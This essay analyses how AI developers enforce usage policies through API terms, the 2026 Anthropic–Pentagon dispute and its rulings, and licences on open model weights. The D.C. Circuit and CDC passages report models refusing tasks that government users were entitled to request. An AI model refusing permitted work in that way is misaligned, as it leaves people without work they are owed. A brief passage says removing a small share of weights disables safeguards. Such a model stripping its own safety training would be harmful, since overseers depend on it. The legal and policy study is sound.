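Both companies' commercial terms require customers to follow the usage policy, so a forbidden use is a breach of contract. Both companies can also revise the policy without renegotiating with every customer. This lets them ban a new kind of abuse when they discover it, but they can lift a ban just as easily, as OpenAI did in January 2024 when it deleted an explicit prohibition on "military and warfare" uses.

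A developer needs a flow-down clause, which requires its customer to pass the restrictions on, to reach the people that customer serves. OpenAI's business terms require customers not to let their end users break its policies. Anthropic lets customers build Claude into their own products, but they may not resell plain access without its approval. Suppose an application builder sells a text-analysis tool to a consultancy, which resells it to the surveillance vendor. If every company has copied the clause into its own contract, each can sue the next one in line. Because of privity, the developer can ordinarily sue only the builder, with which it has a contract, and the builder may not know that the vendor exists.

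A laboratory can cut off a vendor's access even without privity of contract, because closing the builder's account stops the vendor's tool from working. But the builder's other customers, who may include hospitals and schools, lose their tools as well. A laboratory will hesitate to do that on a suspicion, especially if the builder brings in a lot of revenue.

### What the developer can see

A developer can't enforce a rule against a use it doesn't know about. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection in Anthropic's commercial product in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to the usage policy. OpenAI also scans for abuse. To do this, it ordinarily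 keeps what customers send through its API for up to 30 days, though it exempts some approved customers.

These methods work best when a single request is harmful in itself, such as a request for help making a nerve agent. Surveillance consists mostly of ordinary tasks. The vendor might ask a model to translate a message, match two lists of names or summarise a day's posts, and a newspaper might ask for the same things. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would have to look at the whole account and see that the messages came from thousands of people who never agreed to be monitored.

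In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a tool that searched social media for talk of protests against China. The users claimed to be sending reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI found signs that the tool ran on another developer's model, so the ban probably did not stop the surveillance. The users also kept the code that ChatGPT had repaired. A developer cannot disable outputs that have left its service, and terms that restrict them raise many of the same difficulties as licences on downloaded weights.

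Many customers use a model through a cloud company instead of its developer. Amazon, for example, offers Claude through its Bedrock service and tells customers that the companies behind the models cannot read their prompts. Banks and hospitals have good reasons to want this privacy, but it means that Amazon has to look for breaches of Anthropic's rules, and Amazon made no pledge about surveillance on Anthropic's behalf.

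Developers see the least of how their models are used on classified military systems. For these systems, Anthropic handed over a finished model to the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, or one of its main contractors. Anthropic could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't intervene. Lin described the usage policy for this work as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In practice the arrangement was closer to route (a), where the developer has to trust whoever runs the model.

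### How the talks broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

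The Department did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services, which made it hard for them to accept Anthropic's terms.

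Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of the Department's business. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treated it as essential to them.

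Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a boot manufacturer with an army contract from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

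The formal papers came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." The parties reached no agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because the Department had excluded it under two laws.

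### Who should decide what the military does with a model

In the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the dispute as being over who decides which uses of an AI tool are safe. Anthropic wanted the government to agree not to use Claude for two purposes, while the Department held that the decision belonged to it and not to a private company.

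The Department's best argument concerns democratic accountability. Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove a president who abuses the powers that remain. Amodei is not elected, and if a company like his can forbid a lawful operation, it has made military policy for the whole country, which citizens who disagree have no way to change. The argument would apply equally to a company that refused to let its software help defend an ally it disliked.

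The Department also worried about the practical effects of relying on software subject to a supplier's conditions. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, and no commander could sensibly plan around such a call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the Department, likewise argues that there is "operational uncertainty" when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

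Amodei replied to Michael that Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, not on a wish to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic also said it had never objected to a particular operation. A dispute arose after an unnamed executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

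The argument from technical knowledge supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the limit on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a claim about reliability. But its main objection was that AI enables forms of surveillance "that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might buy location records that its staff would find tedious to study, and have a model assemble them into a profile of every person in a city. Even if Anthropic is right that the law has fallen behind, its objection is a judgement about what the law should be, and the Department could reply that Congress should make that judgement.

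That reply shows why the Department was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms, but not that Anthropic had to sell without them. A supplier that declines to provide something isn't governing anyone as long as the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said the Department could. The case for overriding a supplier would be stronger if only one company could provide a capability the country needed, or if every capable developer imposed the same limit.

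The two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The courts had to decide whether the government could go further than ending the relationship. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the Department had passed over the ordinary procurement channels and used a rarely invoked statute.

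### Two laws and two rulings

Lin provisionally blocked all of the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The designation before her rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed out of fear that hostile suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. The law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" such a system. Lin held that Congress had aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

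The Department had also narrowed its technical case. Michael had warned in his assessment that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to deployed models. The Department did not contest that evidence, and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Lin pointed out that the Department tests each new model and decides when to install it, and that any supplier of opaque AI models poses the same risk.

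That left the Department's claim that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael had based this partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". Lin treated these statements as direct evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment. She also held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond. The Department conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin added that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

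The second case went directly to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit because it concerned a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Department obtained AI during a war.

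On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The word "not" is probably missing from the summary, because that argument would have been a reason to join the majority.

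Section 4713 has a wider definition than the law before Lin, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes Anthropic's later petition as saying that the majority took "manipulate" to include arranging, operating or controlling. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but they held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. They said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

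On the facts, the majority emphasised restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users requested. The Department could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would design a future model to refuse work the Department considered authorised. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

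| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No, because it had not threatened covert sabotage | Yes, because it might design Claude to refuse tasks, whatever its motive |
| Why the Department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
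| Procedure | Serious errors, and no chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion |
| Result | Anthropic won against the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | The Department can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

The different definitions explain why the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about motive, since Hegseth made both designations in the same week after the same quarrel. Both courts may have been partly right. A department that wanted unrestricted software had a reason to remove Claude from its own systems even if Amodei had never spoken to the press. It's much harder to find a reason other than punishment for ordering contractors to end their non-military business with Anthropic.

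The D.C. Circuit's reasoning creates a problem for any developer that wants to enforce its principles through technical means. Customers can easily break a contract term unseen, so a careful developer also trains its model to refuse forbidden tasks. The majority treated Anthropic's ability to build in such refusals as part of what made it a risk. The danger looks smaller in Lin's account of the evidence. The refusals she discussed occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Still, a military buyer has reason to ask which tasks a model will refuse, and a developer that trains refusals into its models can't truthfully say there are none.

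### After September

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either through the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the majority had given the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also complained that it had received less procedural protection than organisations accused of foreign terrorism, which are generally entitled to notice and a chance to respond.

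The first complaint is partly persuasive. Almost every software supplier controls its product's design and could make a future version refuse some task. If that control and a contract disagreement are together enough for the Department to use the law against a supplier, it could do so against a wide range of companies. The majority could answer that Anthropic, unlike most suppliers, had publicly listed the tasks it wanted to prevent.

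On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

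Michael repeated the Department's position on CNBC the same day, just after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that a company with such terms could not supply an organisation whose contractors make weapons. Those terms resemble Anthropic's commercial policy more than its last offer to the Department, which by Lin's account kept only the two limits. But his broader point also holds for those two, since a contractor building an autonomous weapon could not have used Claude for it.

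The Department's exclusion of Claude stands for now. The D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, and contractors can use Claude for unrelated business. After Lin's August ruling, a law firm told contractors in a commentary on Mondaq that the designation was no longer in effect. That was incomplete even then, because the D.C. Circuit had left the second designation in force.

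Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It nevertheless went public in November at a value that CNBC's interviewer put at almost $2 trillion. A company of that size can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller laboratory with the same principles might have had to choose between keeping its limits and staying in business, particularly if Hegseth's order to contractors had stood.

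### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to excerpts OpenAI published, the Department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After public criticism, the parties added language saying that the system would not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law.

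The clause on weapons gives OpenAI much less than Anthropic had asked for. It forbids only what law, regulation or the Department's own policy already forbids. If the Department stopped requiring human control over a weapon, and no law or regulation required it, OpenAI's restriction would disappear too, whereas Anthropic's would have remained. The surveillance clause appears to go further, but the word "intentionally" and the reference to existing law could still allow the kind of profiling that worried Anthropic.

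OpenAI argued that its protection came less from the contract's wording than from how it would supply the models. It would run them only in the cloud, keep its own safety systems in place and have cleared employees involved. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". That seems too harsh if OpenAI does operate the safeguards, because it could then see and stop more than Anthropic could on classified systems. But OpenAI has not explained what happens if its safeguards block a use that the contract allows. On the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a supplier that can interrupt a model in use is at least as great a risk as one that can only train it beforehand. The Department is apparently less concerned about this risk when the supplier has accepted its principle about lawful use.

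Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with how the government had treated Anthropic, their employers' competitor. They filed in their personal capacities a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

### Whether procurement rules override a usage policy

Hegseth's January memorandum instructs the Department's own officials to demand an "any lawful use" term in contracts, but it does not cancel any developer's usage policy. A developer is bound by the term only if it signs a contract containing it. The developer could not then rely on its usage policy to forbid a lawful use, because a specific negotiated term would ordinarily prevail over standard conditions that contradict it.

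The older default is more favourable to developers. Under federal procurement rules, agencies generally buy commercial software on the same licence terms as the public, if those terms are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. An agency that buys access to a model without negotiating may therefore accept most of the usage policy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many civilian agencies, proposed a clause that would give the government a right to use AI systems for any lawful purpose. If such a clause became standard, a developer could keep its limits only by giving up federal sales or persuading an official to make an exception.

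A developer also has weaker remedies against the government than against a private customer. Under standard federal terms for commercial purchases, a supplier that believes the government has broken the contract must keep performing while it pursues its claim. The supplier may eventually recover money, but it loses the main advantage of a hosted model, which is the ability to close the account. Anthropic's contracts may have differed because much of the Department's access to Claude came through other companies, but Anthropic had no account to close on a classified system.

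Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so courts have not decided whether the government can use it to compel a developer to supply a model on terms the developer has never offered.

### Accepted limits and refused limits

The dispute does not prove that a usage policy cannot bind a powerful customer. While the old terms applied, the Department used Claude under both limits. It asked Anthropic to remove them and didn't claim a right to ignore them. Neither court held that the limits were void or that Anthropic had acted unlawfully by insisting on them. If the Department had used Claude to spy on Americans in breach of those terms, its status as a government department would not by itself have excused the breach.

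There is less evidence that the limits changed anyone's conduct. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used the model, so the absence of a reported breach is weak evidence of compliance. The Department was determined to remove the limits, which suggests that it took them seriously as legal obligations, though it may have objected on principle without planning either use.

Anthropic could not make the Department accept its terms again. A private customer can also walk away from a negotiation, but it can't label the supplier a national security risk. The government was unusually powerful because it was at once the buyer, the regulator of its own contractors and the authority on security threats. Lin's ruling limits how far the government may use those other powers to punish a supplier, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves it considerable freedom to use them.

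By refusing, Anthropic avoided enabling two uses it thought harmful, but it also lost the contract through which it had restricted them, and the Department could turn to suppliers with looser terms. That outcome satisfies a charter that promises only to "avoid enabling" harm, but not one that promises to prevent it, because the developer has no influence over what the customer does with a competitor's model.

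The surveillance vendor in the example could likewise reject the laboratory's terms and open an account elsewhere, but it could not order the laboratory's other customers to leave. If its biggest client were the Pentagon, the Pentagon might threaten to do so on its behalf, and the laboratory would have to decide whether keeping one small vendor off its service was worth the risk.

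## Licences attached to released model weights

If the surveillance vendor takes route (c), it downloads the laboratory's weights and runs the model on its own machines. The laboratory has no account to suspend and usually cannot see what the vendor does. It could train the model before release to refuse surveillance work, but users can undo such training. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) cites research in which removing 3 per cent of a model's weights was enough to disable its safeguards. The laboratory must therefore rely on the licence attached to the download to restrict what the vendor does.

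### Conditions and covenants

Copyright is a property right that applies to everyone, so privity does not limit it. Nobody may copy or distribute a protected work without the owner's permission, and anyone who downloads a file or uploads it again makes a copy. The owner can attach conditions to that permission. Anyone who breaks the conditions is copying without permission, even if they never read them.

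A licence term can be enforced through copyright only if it is a condition of the permission to copy. A user who breaks a condition loses that permission, so the copying becomes infringement and the owner can ask a court to stop it. Other terms are covenants, which are only promises. Breaking one leaves the permission in place and makes the user liable only for breach of contract, which requires that the user agreed to the contract.

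*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) concerned free software for controlling model railways. Katzer's company had copied some of the software's files into a commercial product without the authors' names and other notices that the licence required. A lower court treated those requirements only as promises. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user kept the notices, and those words usually create a condition under California law.

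Two years later, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, added a further test. A breach of licence terms counts as infringement only if it involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Blizzard's terms for its online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play the game automatically, and MDY sold one. Blizzard argued that players who used bots were copying without permission, because running the game copies its code into the computer's memory. The court held that the ban was a covenant, because Blizzard's real complaint was about cheating. Without this test, the judges reasoned, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

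A ban on mass surveillance looks more like the ban on bots than like the duty to keep the authors' names. The laboratory would be objecting to the vendor's surveillance, and the vendor would copy the weights in the same way for a permitted use. A duty to pass the licence on to the next user is more likely to be a condition, because it governs distribution. A laboratory might therefore find it easier to win an infringement case against a company that redistributes the model without the ban than against one that breaks the ban.

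### What the licences say

The 2022 CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence covers early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and belongs to a family called Open and Responsible AI Licenses, or OpenRAIL. It lets anyone copy, change and sell the model, but an attachment lists forbidden uses, such as harassing people and giving medical advice. The attachment also forbids generating information for law enforcement or immigration processes, for example to predict from someone's writing that they will commit a crime. It does not mention mass surveillance by name. The vendor's system would probably break the law enforcement rule if a police force used it, but it is less clear whether a sale to a foreign intelligence service would.

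The same licence lets a user distribute the model or a derivative "provided that" the user writes the restrictions into an enforceable agreement with the next user and gives notice of them. This wording succeeded in *Jacobsen*. The licence also counts a new model trained on the first model's outputs as a derivative, so its restrictions are meant to cover people who imitate the model without copying its weights.

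Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, one of its open-weight models, incorporates an acceptable use policy. The policy forbids collecting or inferring sensitive information about people without the rights and consents that the law requires, so a vendor whose government clients had legal authority for their surveillance could claim to comply. The policy also forbids activities that risk death or injury, including military uses and espionage, though in November 2024 Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors.

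Anyone who distributes Llama 3.1, or a product that contains it, must supply a copy of the licence. Meta writes that the user "shall" do this and omits the conditional phrase used in OpenRAIL, so a court could more easily read the requirement as a covenant. If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement and require the user to delete the model, but Meta cannot itself delete the user's copy.

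Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, contains no limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains why a developer cannot just add some. Section 2 grants broad rights to use, change and share the work, and section 4 gives a complete list of conditions for redistributing it, none of which concerns the user's purpose. The paper also cites section 9 as showing that users need not accept anything further, but that section concerns warranties that a redistributor chooses to offer. The argument does not depend on section 9, because a laboratory that releases a model under Apache 2.0 has already given a vendor permission to use it for surveillance, whatever the laboratory's charter promises.

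Section 4 of the Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone who modifies a model to put their own terms on the modified version, so restrictions can appear later in the chain. The original developer is in a weaker position if it publishes its restrictions in a separate policy. Alibaba has a usage policy that restricts what people may do with its Qwen models, most of which carry Apache 2.0, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the licences nor the model pages mention it. A vendor that downloaded Qwen could fairly say that it had received an unrestricted licence and no notice of any other terms.

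### Whether developers own copyright in weights

All of this assumes the developer has a copyright to license. Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, argue that it probably does not.

The US Copyright Office will not register material that a machine produced without a human's creative control, and most developers give users whatever rights exist in their models' outputs. Someone who copies a model's answers therefore seldom needs the developer's permission.

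Henderson and Lemley make a similar argument about weights. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but a program automatically adjusts the individual weights, often billions of them. The Copyright Office has compared people who write prompts to customers instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison applies equally to engineers who train models. American copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

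One argument for copyright in model weights is that courts have long protected object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't readily read it. A person who downloads a model also copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas no human wrote an earlier version of the weights.

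That answer deals with object code but doesn't quite settle who counts as an author. American courts have protected photographs since the 19th century because photographers choose the pose, lighting and arrangement, even though they don't choose each speck of colour. A developer that wrote thousands of example conversations to give a model a particular manner could similarly argue that its creative choices are visible in the result. The argument would be harder to make for a model trained mostly on text collected automatically from the internet.

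Developers might claim copyright in other parts of the system. American law protects a creative selection of data, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that collecting whatever is available online is creative, or that the weights resemble the collection closely enough for its copyright to cover them. The software that runs a model is probably protected by copyright, but users can replace it. A developer could also train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, and claim copyright in the stored copy. The developer would then have to argue that models contain copies of their training data, which developers tend to deny when authors sue them.

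Courts have since disagreed about whether models store copies of the works they were trained on. In November 2025 the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. The same month, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Both cases concerned the rights of people whose work was used in training, so they did not decide whether a developer owns the weights. In 2026 Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent on that question, though they too thought it unlikely that copyright protects weights.

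English law may protect developers more. A 1988 statute protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. It is uncertain whether the statute covers weights, and the British government has consulted on abolishing the rule. In the United States, a developer would normally have to ask the Copyright Office to register the weights before suing. It could still sue if the Office refused, but the refusal would help the vendor's case.

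### When copyright law overrides a contract

If the laboratory has no copyright in the model weights, it needs a contract to enforce its licence terms. It can form one with a vendor that downloads the model from an official page by having the vendor click to accept the terms, as Meta requires for Llama. But the vendor could argue that federal copyright law pre-empts (overrides) the state law under which courts would enforce the contract.

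The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. It can do so even when the material isn't protected by copyright, because Congress left facts and ideas free for everyone to use, and private companies could otherwise recreate the rights Congress withheld.

US appeals courts disagree about when federal copyright law overrides contract terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software company's standard terms because a contract binds only its parties, whereas copyright binds everyone. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, claimed that Google had breached its terms by copying the transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim amounted to an attempt to control copying.

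In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social media company X sued a firm that collected and sold public posts, which X's users owned. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco considered the broader question of whether enforcing X's terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He held that X was trying to create a private copyright system by imposing standard terms on hundreds of millions of people. He distinguished this from a contract that two sophisticated parties negotiate, so a laboratory's agreement with a commercial partner would be less open to this objection than the terms on its download page.

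Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to fare worst, because they closely resemble control over copying. They give limits on harmful use a better chance, particularly if the limits are specific. A surveillance ban should be among the safer ones, because whether the vendor breaks it depends on how it uses the weights, not on whether it copies them. Alsup also said that his reasoning would not cover state privacy laws, and a surveillance ban serves a similar purpose.

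The less a restriction has to do with copying, the more likely it is to survive as a contract term, but the less likely a court is to treat a breach as infringement. The laboratory can probably enforce its surveillance ban in some American courts against a vendor that clicked "accept", but it would have much more trouble with a vendor that didn't.

### A model that changes hands twice

Suppose the laboratory releases its model under a licence like OpenRAIL that expressly bans mass surveillance. A start-up accepts the licence, downloads the model and trains it further to summarise chat messages. It then uploads the new version to Hugging Face under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, without mentioning the original terms. The surveillance vendor downloads the start-up's version.

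| | If the weights have copyright | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up, which accepted the licence and then dropped it | Infringement, if passing on the ban was a condition, and breach of contract | Breach of contract, unless copyright law overrides the contract |
| The vendor, which saw only the MIT label | Probably infringement, even if it acted innocently | No liability under the licence |

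If copyright protects the weights, the start-up could not give the vendor wider permission than it had itself. The vendor's ignorance might reduce the damages but would not excuse the copying. If the vendor relied instead on the laboratory's original licence, it would also have to accept the ban.

If copyright did not protect the weights, the laboratory could sue only the start-up, unless the vendor had paid the start-up to remove the licence. In that case, the vendor might be liable for inducing a breach of contract. Even against the start-up, the laboratory would struggle to show that surveillance of other people had cost it money. If the start-up had left the licence out through carelessness, the licence terms would not bind the vendor or anyone else who downloaded the new version.

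Restrictions are even less likely to bind someone who uses only a model's outputs. If the start-up posted the original model's summaries online and the vendor trained its own system on them, the vendor would have copied text that the laboratory doesn't own, and would have no agreement with the laboratory. The OpenRAIL definition of a derivative covers the new system, but the vendor would never have accepted that licence.

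Henderson and Lemley also considered whether developers could use laws against hacking or breaking digital locks. These laws are unlikely to help against the vendor, because it took a file that the start-up had offered to everyone.

After the weights of its first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. In 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its limits on harmful use, even though people openly used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent. Developers may avoid suing because they collect training data from websites whose terms forbid it. If a developer persuaded a court to enforce standard terms strictly, those websites could use the ruling against it. Cost may be a lesser reason, since some of these companies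 are among the largest in the world.

### How often restrictions survive

Most models are released without restrictions on use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Responsible AI licences accounted for 12.1 per cent and open-source licences for 61.5 per cent. Restrictions are somewhat more common among popular models. Chae and colleagues found that 106 of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 (21.2 per cent) came with an acceptable use policy.

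People who modify a model with a restrictive licence often publish their version under a different one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, compared the licences of parent models with those of the models people made from them. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, which lists forbidden uses. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids those uses.

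The losses appear much larger when programmers build models into applications. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched code on GitHub for the names of 9,112 popular models and found 136,375 repositories that actually ran one or more of them, covering 6,999 models. It then compared each model's licence with the licences in the repositories that used it. Only 0.4 per cent of links from a model with a machine-learning licence led to an application with the same type of licence. Across all types of licence, 35.5 per cent of links from models to applications dropped restrictive terms in favour of permissive ones.

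The 0.4 per cent figure probably overstates how many people broke a licence. An application can fetch a model from Hugging Face by name without containing the weights. Its author may put an MIT licence on the code without claiming to relicense the model, and users still get the weights from a page that displays the original terms. The figure is better evidence that someone who reads only the application's licence will almost never learn that some uses of the model are forbidden.

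*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) puts the survival rate for the same kind of licence at 4.2 per cent. This is about ten times higher than the other estimate, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both are very low. Carelessness may explain much of the loss. A tool that Jewitt and colleagues built to recommend compatible licences found a solution for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications, so most programmers could have respected the original terms and still used the model.

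### Who can sue

Developers rarely enforce their own terms, so it matters whether anyone else can, and a Californian case about televisions may help answer that. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that promotes free software, bought a Vizio television in 2018. The television ran software under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires distributors to offer recipients the source code, the form that programmers can read and edit. The Conservancy sued Vizio in 2021, saying the company had not supplied the complete code.

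According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases about this version of the GPL. The Conservancy sued as a consumer instead, arguing that Vizio had made a contract with the software's authors and that buyers of the television were intended beneficiaries of that contract. Vizio tried to have federal courts decide the case, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright licence. LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reported that a federal judge rejected that argument in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court.

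In December 2023 the state court held that copyright law did not pre-empt the Conservancy's contract claim, and it refused to end the case without a trial (DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024)). The ruling is encouraging for developers who want to enforce a licence as a contract, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts. The case also concerned a duty to hand over source code, which differs from a ban on a particular use.

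Judge Sandy Leal issued two further rulings in December 2025, described in FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026). On 4 December she tentatively found that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code for one television. On 23 December she held that Vizio did not have to supply code that would work as a replacement on the same device. Today's General Counsel's *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source and General Public License* notes that she refused to read implied terms into the licence. A court that took the same approach to a use-restricted licence would probably enforce only the prohibitions listed in it, even if the developer's charter clearly showed an intention to forbid more.

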